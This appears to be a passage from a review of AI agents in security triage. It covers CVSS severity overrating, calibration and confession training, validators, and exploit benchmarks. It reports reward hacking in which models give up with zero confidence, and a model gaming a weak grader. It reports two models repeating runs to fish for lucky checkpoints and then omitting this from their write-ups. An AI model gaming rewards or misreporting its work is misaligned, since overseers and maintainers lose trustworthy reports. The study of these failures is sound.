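They tried the form on four reports: the path traversal, two flaws that let an attacker run commands or code, and a website that didn't ask for a password when someone changed an account's e-mail address. A model that hadn't seen the published scores filled in the forms. Claude Haiku 5.5, working without tools, and Claude Opus 5.5, with a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, then scored each original report and its completed form.

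The form worked as intended in the e-mail case. Given the original report, Opus reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, which the finder had never claimed. It scored the report 6.1. Given the form, it still mentioned a possible takeover but gave a score of 4.2. Its score for the path traversal fell from 9.1 to 7.5 because the form included the loss of availability only among the claimed consequences. Its score for the code injection fell from 9.8 to 7.8 because the form listed the vulnerable function's caller as local.

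An earlier version of the e-mail form explicitly stated that the finder had not claimed a takeover, and Opus scored that version 2.4. That one remark moved the score by 1.8 points, nearly as much as switching from the report to the form, which moved it by 1.9.

The form could also lead a model to score too little of what an attacker could do. The path traversal's proof of concept had created a file but hadn't overwritten one, and the form described the attacker's control over file contents as conditional. Haiku scored little more than the created file and gave the flaw a 4.0. Both models avoided this mistake on the two flaws that let an attacker run commands or code. They scored what the attacker could do, even though the proofs of concept had shown only a ten-second delay and an empty file. Feng and colleagues think the score should reflect the capability the attacker has right after using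 the flaw. CVSS doesn't define that capability, so whoever fills in the form has to decide what it includes.

Listing the unknown facts led the models to acknowledge uncertainty more often but did not resolve it. Haiku rated four reports on eight metrics each, and of those 32 judgments it marked 10 as undetermined when working from the original reports and 26 when working from the forms. The extra undetermined ratings may be honest, but they give a maintainer little help in deciding what to fix first.

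The trial is too small to show whether the form improves accuracy. The two models differed in ability and tools, and a model, rather than the finders, filled in the forms. A finder paid by severity would also know to exaggerate in the field for the attacker's capability. The researchers leave open whether anyone could check that field automatically.

### Models also overrate short, neutral descriptions

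If persuasive reports were the main cause of overrating, models should rate severity much more accurately from neutral text. Several studies in effect tested this by using CVE entries. These are public records that give each known vulnerability a number and a short description, typically written after someone has confirmed the flaw.

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave more than 31,000 vulnerability descriptions to six models. GPT-5 did best, judging 79% of the individual severity metrics correctly on average. Always choosing each metric's most common value would have achieved 57%. GPT-5's advantage over this baseline varied a lot by metric. For attack complexity, it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for always answering Low.

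The 79% accuracy per metric and Feng and colleagues' 49.58% measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. If errors on the eight metrics were independent, a model with GPT-5's accuracies would get the whole vector right only about 15% of the time. But errors tend to cluster in the same entries, so the true share is probably higher.

Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025), in *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, had earlier tested seven language models on the same kind of task. Even the best was right less than half the time on privileges required and on availability. The newer GPT-5 did better on both, at 72% and 68%, but they were still its two weakest metrics. Marchiori and colleagues also found that methods which convert a description into numbers and then classify it did better than language models on all three impact metrics, while the language models did better on attack vector and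 attack complexity.

Some of the difficulty comes from the descriptions. All six models that Jafarikhah and colleagues tested got availability wrong for the same 28.7% of entries, and combining the models' answers raised the average accuracy by only one point. The researchers blame missing details, such as what access an attacker needs. They base this partly on GPT-4o's explanations of its own mistakes, which are weak evidence, but the shared errors also support this explanation.

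Missing details can raise severity scores even if nobody exaggerates. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models often answered Network when the right attack vector was Local, and often answered that no user interaction was needed when it was. Each wrong answer is the more common value for its metric and the more severe one. A model that fills gaps with the more common value will therefore tend to overrate how easy an attack is.

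Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, measured this tendency to overrate severity. They trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on CVE entries from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 entries from 2024. The model got 69.9% of the severity levels right. It rated 7,568 entries Critical, compared with 4,800 in the official data, and correctly labelled only 11.4% of the Low ones. On average, its scores were 0.33 points too high.

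A word-counting method in the same study also rated severity 0.33 points too high on average. Feng and colleagues concluded that only language models overrate severity, because their own word-counting baseline rated most reports Medium. Dixit and colleagues' result contradicts this, at least for short descriptions. It also suggests that persuasive writing is only part of the cause.

Training data probably contributes as well. Fewer than 2% of the training entries were Low, so a model could score well while almost never predicting Low. When Dixit and colleagues gave rare values more weight, the share of Low entries that the word-counting method recognised rose from 6.2% to only 19.2%.

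Raw reports are harder to score than polished descriptions. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on official descriptions using the bug reports and mailing-list posts that precede them. The model's average error rose from 0.89 to 1.31 points. The paper's own system first removes sentences unrelated to security, then uses a language model for the four metrics about how an attack works and a small trained classifier for scope and impact. This reduced the error to 0.72. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because it was built for early reports and the older model wasn't trained on any.

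*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, cites work showing that a model's severity judgments change with the product and with the other reports in the queue.

### Newer models and fuller instructions

Among the models in Feng and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy didn't rise with ability. DeepSeek-R1, which is built for reasoning, scored below GPT-4o. The researchers therefore argue that the models' age matters little, but the models date from 2023 to early 2025, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about those of late 2026. In the trial of the form, Opus 5.5 made no arithmetic errors, though it did infer an account takeover that nobody had claimed.

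Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 agent set-ups on the code of one real product, using 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. The agents rated the severity of their own findings. Together they found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities, whose final ratings were 29 Critical, 62 High, 169 Medium and 5 Low. Feedback from maintainers indicated that the models' ratings were typically too high, but the study doesn't report how often.

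The researchers attribute this to agents seeing the source code but not everything that protects the running system, such as a firewall, a login step in front of the service or a limit on requests. The report is again missing information, but here the agent never had it, so rewriting the report wouldn't supply it.

The five Low ratings don't prove that 2026 models can't recognise minor flaws, because the study's main instructions listed Critical, High and Medium as the security ratings and didn't mention Low. The instructions also tied ratings to types of flaw. For example, the second most common type found, which lets an attacker make the server send requests to other machines, counted as High, or as Critical if it reached internal services. An agent that followed the instructions would have given many high ratings whatever the circumstances.

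After the search, each model reviewed its own findings and could correct its severity ratings, under a second prompt that warned that models tend to overrate severity. According to Galea Curmi and Wilde, the final ratings could still be too high compared with those of a person who knows how the system is deployed, so a general warning evidently can't replace that knowledge.

More specific instructions may help with other errors. When Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025) added explicit knowledge to the prompt for vulnerability assessment, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59% to over 82%, and DeepSeek's rose from 48% to 78%. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, changing the prompt changed GPT-4o's performance by only about five points, and they concluded that better prompts wouldn't raise the limit on performance. But they deliberately kept the CVSS rules out of their example reports. Their result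 shows that asking a model to work in steps does little. It is weaker evidence about giving the model the definitions it should apply, which ought to help with scope in particular, since the specification already settles that question.

### When the official scores disagree

All of these accuracy figures depend on the published score being right. Feng and colleagues compared Huntr's score with the one in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, for the four reports in the trial of the form. The two scores matched only for the path traversal report.

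| Report | Huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Code injection | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| E-mail change without a password | 8.1 | 3.5 |

In the e-mail case, the Huntr score includes the account takeover that the finder never claimed. Opus's 4.2 is therefore almost four points below Huntr's score and slightly above the other official score. The form made the models look less accurate when measured against Huntr's scores.

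These disagreements are common. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared NVD's scores with those of the organisations that issue CVE numbers, including software vendors, researchers and bounty platforms. The scores differed for about 61% of the 43,997 vulnerabilities that both sides had scored. When vendors and NVD disagreed, the vendors' scores tended to be more than a point higher.

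Bounty platforms disagreed with NVD unusually often about integrity and availability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finders may emphasise certain impacts to qualify for a reward. This fits the incentive theory, but the evidence is thin because the data cover only four platforms, and when the platforms' overall scores differed from NVD's, the platforms' scores weren't significantly higher.

Two organisations can give the same flaw different severity scores and both be right, because a flaw can be less severe in a product that ships with an extra protection switched on than in the original software.

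Other disagreements come from different policies on missing information. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to score the worst case when key facts are missing. Feng and colleagues count this as an error when a model does it, and they read the specification to mean that assessors should score only what the evidence supports. But FIRST's own user guide recommends assuming a reasonable worst case for flaws in software libraries, and Opus did this for the command injection. A model that assumes the worst may therefore be copying an accepted practice, especially if it learned from NVD's scores.

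Individual assessors aren't consistent either. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 professional CVSS users and found that they disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope even for common types of flaw. Jafarikhah and colleagues, citing this work, report that 68% of participants changed their ratings when they scored the same vulnerabilities again.

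Nobody knows what accuracy a perfect assessor would score on Feng and colleagues' 240 reports, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 50% and 100% comes from the models' errors. The researchers suggest collecting several independent vectors for each report, with reasons, and accepting any that an expert could defend. This would matter for training as well as testing. Zhang and colleagues found that prediction models trained on one organisation's scores could lose up to 40% of their accuracy on another's, and they warn that such models may learn an organisation's appetite for risk instead of severity. In the e-mail case, an agent would learn to count the account takeover if it were rewarded for matching Huntr's scores, and to leave it out if it were rewarded for matching NVD's.

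## Experiments in training models to state confidence and admit faults

Severity is hard to train on when the official scores disagree. The main experiments on training models to state their confidence instead use trivia, mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer immediately.

The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing.

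### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer, and they subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual score:

```
reward = y − (q − y)²
```

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, this reward gives the model a reason to look for right answers, unlike the plain Brier rule.

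Some other proper scoring rules would fail here. The logarithmic rule's penalties grow without limit, so a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. With the usual reward, the model got 63.0% of test questions right and had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03.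 In a similar experiment on mathematics, accuracy was almost the same under both rewards (72.9% and 72.7%), and the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on paragraphs had a calibration error of 0.21, which was much better than the 0.46 under the usual reward but still large. The model also continued to give high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

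Asking a model to think about its uncertainty reduced its error much less than training it on the combined reward did. When Damani and colleagues gave the model trained on the usual reward this instruction, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of just 0.09, even when they told it to skip this reflection.

A second model was also trained to judge the first one's answers, much as some security pipelines use a separate agent to review findings. It did nearly as well on familiar questions, with an error of 0.07, and in mathematics it separated right from wrong answers better than the first model's stated confidence did. But this approach requires training and running two models.

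### What calibration cost in later experiments

Later studies confirmed that the combined reward improves calibration, but several found that it lowered accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on mathematics and programming, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on agents that answer questions using a search engine.

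| Study | Model and test | Accuracy: usual → combined reward | Calibration error: usual → combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, questions on paragraphs | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, five mathematics tests | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 32.0% → 26.7% | 0.39 → 0.23 |
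| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, search (Natural Questions) | 43.1% → 22.3% | 0.53 → 0.09 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, search (Natural Questions) | 45.7% → 28.5% | 0.45 → 0.12 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, search (Natural Questions) | 61.1% → 65.2% | 0.36 → 0.22 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, search (SimpleQA, unfamiliar questions) | 40.7% → 24.4% | 0.44 → 0.05 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the large losses to reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task. Under the combined reward, any answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. This matters most for hard questions, because an honest attempt with probability p of success earns p² on average. At a 10% chance of success, that is 0.01, hardly more than giving up earns, whereas the usual reward would average 0.1. A model that gives up and states a confidence of 0 is also perfectly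 calibrated on that question, so giving up probably accounts for part of the low errors in the table.

Their remedy gives a reward of at least 1 for any right answer, even one stated with low confidence, and at most 0 for a wrong one. The smallest model's accuracy on Natural Questions recovered to 45.5%, but its calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.30. If the remedy's two calibration weights are equal, it is equivalent to the earlier reward with more weight on correctness, so developers still have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for better calibration.

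Ma and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the stated confidence. They argue that mixing the two rewards causes a conflict in an overconfident model, because changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the target for its confidence in each answer combines the success rate across all eight with whether that answer was right.

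With this separation, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% on the five mathematics tests, with a calibration error of 0.13. Under the usual reward, it scored 57.4% when it had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it didn't. On the programming test in the table, it scored 31.4% with the separation, close to the 32.0% under the usual reward.

### When stated confidence hardly moves

A model can also reduce its calibration error without learning which of its answers to doubt. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open-weight models before any confidence training. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

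Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries during training. If a model states 95% confidence in 99 answers out of 100, it will rarely try 40%, even where 40% would have scored better. Wang and colleagues proved that the strength of the push towards or away from each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it.

In one experiment, training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward reduced its calibration error, but its confidence didn't get any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model mostly moved between a few high confidence values until they matched its average accuracy. A maintainer would struggle to use such scores to pick out the real findings, as with an agent that gives every finding 60%. Ma and colleagues used the same reward, model and set of training problems, but in their tests the chance that a right answer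 had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53% to 75%. The outcome evidently depends on details of the set-up.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. Over 437 training steps on trivia questions, a 14-billion-parameter model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers did little tuning of these runs and conclude only that calibration was not easy to achieve.

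Wang and colleagues propose showing the model examples of low confidence before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's overall success rate and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the targets still average 60%. The model then learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage to five reinforcement learning methods improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed about the same.

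### Training a model to respect a threshold

A recipient could ask to see only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, instead of asking for a numerical confidence level. Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of confidence threshold for tests, with a penalty for wrong answers that rises with the threshold. Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to follow any threshold given in its prompt, but the model largely ignored the threshold.

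He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. It collects several attempts at the same question, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If six of eight attempts are right and two are wrong, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives each right answer a training signal of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A penalty of 9 gives exactly the same signals, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. The threshold in the prompt therefore has almost no effect on what the model learns. The size of the penalty changes the signals only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

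Their version leaves out the division. It also gradually scales down the rewards at high thresholds, because the penalty for a wrong answer would otherwise grow large enough to destabilise training. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and knowledge questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to about 81%.

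The model responds to the threshold but doesn't fully meet it. A user who asked for 90% reliability would have received about 81% on average. A maintainer might still want this kind of control, because the same model can send more reports to a large security team and fewer to a single volunteer.

### Rewarding confessions

Confidence training doesn't directly address an agent that misdescribes its own actions, for example by reporting a takeover it never attempted. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method aimed at this kind of failure.

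After giving its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking receives an instruction to write a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty. This grade never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare this to a tip line that rewards offenders for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from the offence.

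OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including cheating and breaking instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model did not confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

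In an experiment with a deliberately weak grader, the model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which received higher scores even as a stronger grader found them getting worse. Surprisingly, the model's confessions became more accurate although the same weak grader scored them, and by the end of training it confessed to nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that giving a true account backed by evidence is usually easier than inventing a false one that convinces the grader. This difference in difficulty resembles Spence's condition for an informative signal, and it may disappear if models become good enough at inventing evidence.

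When a confession missed a violation, it was usually because the model was confused about its instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that misreads an ordinary crash as memory corruption therefore wouldn't know it had an error to confess. The method also doesn't change the main answer, so an inflated report would still reach the maintainer unless somebody read the confession first and acted on it. OpenAI used relatively little computation and data, and calls the work a proof of concept.

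*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its normal work, so it could in theory make that work worse. Its alternative trains a small set of additional weights for honest reporting and keeps them switched off during the main task. The paper also describes an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models became more likely to admit to hidden goals in adversarial tests, which suggests that training on easy cases can carry over to harder ones.

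### Practising on planted flaws

A program with a planted flaw is the closest equivalent, for security agents, to a question with a known answer. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to insert vulnerabilities into real open-source C and C++ projects. Each altered program still had to pass the project's own tests, as software with an undiscovered vulnerability normally does. A proof of concept also had to trigger the flaw in the altered program but not in the original.

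From 16,172 attempts, the team kept 1,034 flaws in 80 projects. When an agent had a single try and no extra analysis, 68.2% of its changes compiled and passed the tests, but none passed the full check. Plausible-looking code was a poor guide to whether a working vulnerability existed.

The researchers then recorded stronger models repairing the planted flaws and trained smaller models to imitate them. They used the same automatic check to identify successful repairs and threw out any run in which the agent claimed success but failed the check. A 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 improved from 58.0% to 72.7% on a benchmark of security repairs.

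Training also made models test their work more often. The 12-billion-parameter model tested an edit in 20.7% of tasks before training and 82.7% after, and its score rose from 8.7% to 16.0%. This is encouraging for honest reporting, because an agent that tests its own repair has at least seen whether it works.

But imitating only successful runs gives a model no examples of an agent accurately reporting that it failed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, kept wrong answers in their training data so that the model could learn to attach low confidence to them. Every CyberForge exercise also contains a flaw, so a model that learned its confidence from these exercises might assign too high a probability to flaws in ordinary code, where most suspicions turn out to be false.

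None of this rewards an agent for rating severity honestly. Lbath and colleagues compare CyberForge with ten other systems for training or testing security models. Their list of tasks includes detecting, demonstrating, exploiting and patching flaws, and writing secure code, but not rating severity or stating confidence. The comparison can't show that nobody rewards honest severity ratings, because it is short and dates from August 2026, and because AI companies may train their own security models in ways they haven't published.

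Even with planted flaws, an automatic check can confirm that a reported flaw exists and that someone else can trigger it, but not how much harm it would do in a particular company's system.

### From short answers to long projects

A security agent may work for hours and then summarise hundreds of steps in a page, so it has many more chances to mislead than a model answering a trivia question. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, saw this happen in a different kind of long project. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

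Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their records show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote in its record that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

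Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail while barely acknowledging the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say that these descriptions weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. They leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The study covers only one research task, but it shows that strong models can mislead through omissions that a reader could detect only by checking the record of the run. A vulnerability report that left out nine failed attempts before one success would mislead in a similar way.

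The tools an agent uses may also affect its confidence. Xuan and colleagues measured a small model's confidence in its wrong answers, with and without tools. On one set of trivia questions, training it to use a search engine raised this confidence from 88% to 95%. On one mathematics contest, training it to run code lowered it from 97% to 87%. They suggest that code often fails visibly, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. If the pattern carries over to security agents, they should be better calibrated about a crash they can trigger than about an attack path they have found only by reading code.

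Calibration rewards also need a verdict on each claim, and a maintainer may take weeks to give one. Xuan and colleagues say their method doesn't address such delays. By the time the verdict arrives, the developer may be training a newer version of the model than the one that made the claim. When Ma and colleagues trained confidence on answers that didn't come from the current version of the model, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 60.8% to 56.3%, and calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.22.

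Repeating long projects also takes a lot of compute. Ma and colleagues' method compares eight attempts at each problem, which takes little compute for a mathematics question. Eight attempts at a project the size of Epoch AI's would take 24,000 hours of chip time and yield a single comparison. *RL-ARC* (2026) gets more from each attempt by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, but it too scores confidence against a known final answer.

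Confessions depend less on late verdicts, because OpenAI's grader works without labels showing whether the model really followed its instructions. A grader could in principle assess an agent's account of its own work as soon as the run ended, before a maintainer opened the report. It might catch an agent that never attempted the takeover it described, but the maintainer would still have to decide whether the flaw deserves a Medium or a High severity rating.

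## Tests that run the claimed flaw

Confidence rewards and confessions are meant to make an agent's own account more reliable. A validator is a separate program that runs the claimed attack and checks whether it worked, often within seconds, so there is less need to rely on the agent's account.

Dolan-Gavitt builds AI agents for security testing at the company XBOW. In his August 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, he explained that an agent's claim to have found a vulnerability isn't enough, because vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 pieces of code, only one of which is vulnerable, and is right 99% of the time. It will probably flag the vulnerable piece, but it will also flag about 100 others, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

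Letting the model run commands doesn't fully solve this. One agent in the talk appeared to have read a server's password file, but a misplaced quotation mark had caused it to read its own machine's password file instead.

XBOW therefore specifies in advance what evidence an agent must provide, and checks it with ordinary code that uses no language model. To test whether outsiders can read private files, the company plants a long random string in a file on the server. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly read the file, because the string is too long to guess. To test whether an attacker can inject commands into a database, the agent must supply two requests that should make the database pause for different lengths of time. The checking code then sends both requests itself and measures the difference. The agent can adapt the requests to each target, which older scanners do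 poorly.

A validator could distinguish between the two reports on Crumbsheet, the recipe service. To test the crash claim, it would start a clean copy, upload the recipe for zero servings and check that the process stops. To test the takeover claim, it would require the attack to make the server write a random string to a particular file. The recipe can't do that, so the takeover claim would fail however convincing the report was.

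XBOW can plant strings only in systems it controls, such as its own copies of open-source programs. It has to check other people's live websites from outside, for example by opening a page in a browser and looking for signs that an attacker's script ran. Some of these checks rely on rough indications, and Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that they let through somewhat more false findings.

Automatic checks also let an agent fail many times without taking up anyone's time. In one large search, XBOW attacked each program 100 times with each of four groups of attacks. It reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting. Finding the maintainers and sending them the reports was the hardest step to automate.

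### Strict and lenient checks

The designer of a validator must choose between accepting some false findings and rejecting some real ones. Dolan-Gavitt's example is a flaw that lets an attacker read any file on a server. For a lenient validator, one request that returns a standard system file is enough. Such files look much the same on many machines, so the validator may accept a false finding. A strict validator requires a script that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. That test is much harder to pass by accident, but it can reject a real flaw that exposes only some files or works only some of the time.

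Agents sometimes satisfy a check without having found a real flaw, so the validators themselves need testing.

How strict the check should be depends on what happens to the findings it accepts. A lenient check may be fine if an expert will review every one, but a stricter check makes more sense if they go straight to volunteer maintainers.

### What counted as proof in three systems

Three research systems from 2026 use validators to sort suspected flaws. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the suspected type of a flaw and its location in a web application's code. The agents attacked a running copy of the application, and a test checked for a predefined effect, such as a changed database record.

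*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) recognises eight effects of an attack, including reading a protected file, bypassing a login and running commands on the server. The agent works on one machine, while the target and the checker run on another. The checker plants random values that the agent can learn only through a successful attack. For attacks that make the server connect to an outside machine, Ulysses blocks the agent from making that connection itself.

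*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of proof. A proof of vulnerability shows that code violates a security property when tested in isolation. A proof of exploitability shows that an attacker gains a new ability against a running copy of the whole system. To test exploitability, the checker sets a challenge with a random secret, such as retrieving it from a protected file, and accepts only a correct response.

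| System | What the agent starts with | Candidates with an accepted proof of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | Type and location of a known flaw | 12 of 40 |
| Ulysses | Public facts about a known flaw, but no attack | 10 of 25 |
| Ulysses | Warnings from a code scanner | 3 of 25 |
| Ulysses | The source code and a running copy | 4 of 25 |
| Antiproof | Candidates from its own search of 50 projects | 510 of 17,574 |

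The percentages can't be compared directly. All of the AXE and Ulysses targets were known vulnerabilities, so every failure meant missing a real one. Antiproof's candidates came from a search designed to overlook as little as possible, and many of them were presumably false.

Of those 17,574 candidates, 1,212 passed the check for a proof of vulnerability and 510 passed the one for a proof of exploitability. The gap varied greatly by project. In vLLM, a program for running language models, 56 candidates had a proof of vulnerability and 49 had a proof of exploitability. In the operating system FreeBSD, the numbers were 180 and 3. A crash in an isolated test is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can do anything useful, although some of FreeBSD's other flaws may be exploitable in ways the agent didn't find.

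The researchers had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and they had received 12 CVE numbers when they published. Disclosure was still under way, so more than 12 findings could be real. But outsiders had confirmed only a small part of the 510, so the results are better evidence of how much validation can filter out than of how often maintainers would agree with what remains.

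A case study of Letta, a platform for AI agents, also tested AXE on imprecise warnings. The researchers chose nine warnings from a code scanner and gave each to AXE separately. AXE produced working attacks for four. Three of these confirmed the same known vulnerability, and the fourth exposed a different one with no public record. The researchers inspected the other five warnings by hand and found no way for an outsider to reach the flagged code.

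### When agents judge their own attacks

Oke and colleagues had agents attack small test programs, some with real vulnerabilities and some without. The agents decided whether their attacks had worked, with no independent check. The results combine three language models and two tools that suggested where to look.

| Who decides whether the attack worked | Precision |
|---|---|
| A simple agent | 19.3% |
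| The agents in the full Ulysses system | 42.2% |
| The independent checker | 100%, by construction |

About four in five of the simple agent's claimed successes were wrong, compared with nearly three in five of the full system's, though both had the same tools. Oke and colleagues think the full system did better because it tested more explanations before reporting. They attribute the remaining errors to agents relying on their own reasoning when the attack's effect isn't visible.

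The 100% figure follows from the design. Ulysses reports a success only if the checker has detected one, so the figure would hold even if the system proved almost nothing. The percentages for the agents are measurements, but they come from artificial programs and from models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5, so stronger models' self-assessments may be more accurate.

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct report either. When Sajadi and colleagues followed AXE's written instructions in a fresh environment, 11 of its 12 proofs worked. In the other case, the record of the run contained the right commands, but the report included steps incompatible with them. The attack was real, but a maintainer who followed the report would have failed to reproduce it. Someone therefore has to test the written instructions as well as the attack the agent originally ran.

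### Measuring how far a flaw can be taken

Exploitability is a matter of degree, but most validators give only a yes or no. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades it on a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers, using 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. V8's sandbox confines the memory that a page's code can use, so an attacker who corrupts memory inside the sandbox still has to escape it.

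Each agent received a description of the flaw and the code change that fixed it, then had up to 300 turns to build an attack. The table shows the number of flaws on which each of three models reached each tier, based on its best results from three runs.

| Tier | What the attack must do | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
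| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example with a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | Gain control over objects or memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | Reach memory outside the sandbox, or learn where it is | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Take control of what the program executes | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The grader uses no language model. For tier 4, it compares how the flawed and repaired versions of V8 respond to the same input. For the higher tiers, it tests reproducibility by setting random challenges and requiring success in three rounds with different memory layouts. The three-round rule denied credit to 429 submissions with fixed memory addresses, which can't work once the layout changes. It also gives too little credit to a real attack that works only some of the time.

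Lee and Brumley propose using the ladder for triage. If an agent can use one reported flaw to cause a crash and another to reach memory outside the sandbox in the same number of turns, the second deserves attention sooner. These results are much better evidence of severity than the word "Critical" in a report. The ladder also separates triggering a flaw from exploiting it. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the flaws but turned only about half of those into full control.

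The result depends on who tries to exploit the flaw, though. GPT-5.5 reached the top tier on just one flaw, so a maintainer who relied on it would have underrated at least 17 others. Experts made the same mistake. Lee and an experienced exploit developer had privately discussed one attack route and dismissed it as too complex to work reliably, but Mythos Preview then carried it out.

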